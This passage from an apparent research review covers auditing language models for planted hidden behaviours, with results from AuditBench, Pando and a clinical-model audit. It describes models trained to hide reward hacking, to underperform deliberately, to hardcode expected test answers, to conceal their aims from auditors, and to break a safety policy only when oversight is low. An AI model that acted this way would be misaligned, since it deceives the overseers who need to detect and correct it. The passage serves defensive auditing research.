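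These objections matter less for auditing than for claims about a new ability. A reviewer looking for a backdoor has no reason to care whether the auditor used Python or an established method. Goedecke's point about the input layer does matter, because the inputs of those networks have known meanings, which a reviewer of a language model's middle layers doesn't have. The repair of Qwen also started from a known symptom. The prompt mentioned repetition as a possible problem, and the model's documentation warns about it.

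Auditors of this kind seem likely to improve. In tests by the Turing researchers, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had identified 28 of 29 networks correctly. The poisoning tests imposed an artificial handicap by allowing no calculations with code, and the researchers spent only three days on the whole study. They also suggest, more modestly, that agents could take over the repetitive work of inspecting millions of features.

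A capable enough reader might not need a list of unsafe structures. Human reviewers sometimes find a flaw in code that fits no existing rule, because they understand what the code does and what it should do. A language model that understood another network's computation could likewise compare it with a policy written in plain English. But Astra would have to explain what a model does as well as notice that it is odd, and it never gave such an explanation in the tests on poisoned models. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient inspection can find certain backdoors in some kinds of network, even with access to all the weights.

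### Audits that can run the model

Most auditors have no reason to limit themselves to the weights. In an auditing game, researchers hide a behaviour in a model and others try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, using a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward signal and hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. In another game that year, teams that could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

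Human teams can play such a game only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or making up citations. They trained some versions on conversations that show the behaviour and others on documents that describe it, then trained all of them not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

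The agent could always chat with the model, and in each test it had at most one further tool:

| Additional tool | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of the conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
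| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without access to the model's internals and needed a second model to generate many varied prompts. Tools that use a model's internals had mixed results. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered average success by nearly four percentage points. No tool of any kind improved success by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

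Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, with some exceptions. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 to 8 runs out of 16, because features about regulation and criticism of government helped it choose what to ask. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected answers, they revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent saw these features but had no rule for identifying them as relevant, and it went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code.

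In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a tool can identify what drives a decision. They trained 720 versions of a small Gemma model to answer yes or no according to hidden rules about ten fields. In one scenario, which resembles the candidate rule about being tested, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. Its hidden rule might be to do so only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. An AI agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with a tool's output, and had to predict the model's remaining decisions.

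Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some had learned to explain it falsely, and others had no training in explaining themselves. When truthful explanations were available, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. Otherwise, gradient-based methods, which measure how much a small change in each field would affect the answer, improved accuracy by 3–5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

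Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the difference between representing a field and using it. The autoencoders' output mostly reflected the prompt's fields and their values, whether or not the decision depended on them. It could show that a model registers the level of oversight, which any competent reader of the prompt would do. The gradients came closer to showing whether the level of oversight changes the decision, which is how models A and B differ.

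Planted behaviours may be a poor guide to natural ones. *Would this change your answer* (2026) notes that researchers implant them with narrow training and that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to natural behaviours. Planted behaviours can also be faint. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from a smaller set that accompanies AuditBench, and only seven showed their documented behaviour clearly enough to pass. The paper's own method worked on all seven. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), audits from the outside succeeded more often on models that readily stated their planted bias (correlation 0.79). The lead of outside audits over internal tools might therefore shrink with a model that conceals its aims well.

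AuditBench also does not measure false alarms, which account for much of the work of analysing code. Every model in it has a hidden behaviour, and there is no penalty for getting nine guesses out of ten wrong.

### An audit with defect types

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did count false alarms, in a field that already has norms. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke and made 24 flawed copies. Each copy had one of three defects: it underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, reversed the effect of an established risk factor, or had an implausible jump at some value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. These are defect types in the CWE's sense, with definitions a program can check. But the definitions describe what a model predicts rather than how its weights are arranged,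 so they apply to both decision trees and neural networks.

Astra could query the models but not inspect their internals, and it had no information about which defects to expect. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written with knowledge of the three defect types found all 24 flaws, so ordinary rules were enough once people had defined the defects. In an earlier study with simulated networks, Liu and Yang found that a language model with a calculator did equally well whether it was given the weights or could only query the network.

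Queries were enough partly because the flaws were easy to encounter. The underestimated subgroups, for example, made up 6–13% of patients, whereas a backdoor's trigger might never appear in a sample. The audits also produced many false alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% were not confirmed. Most of those were real irregularities too small to count under the chosen threshold, but 15% of the 1,089 did not exist in the model.
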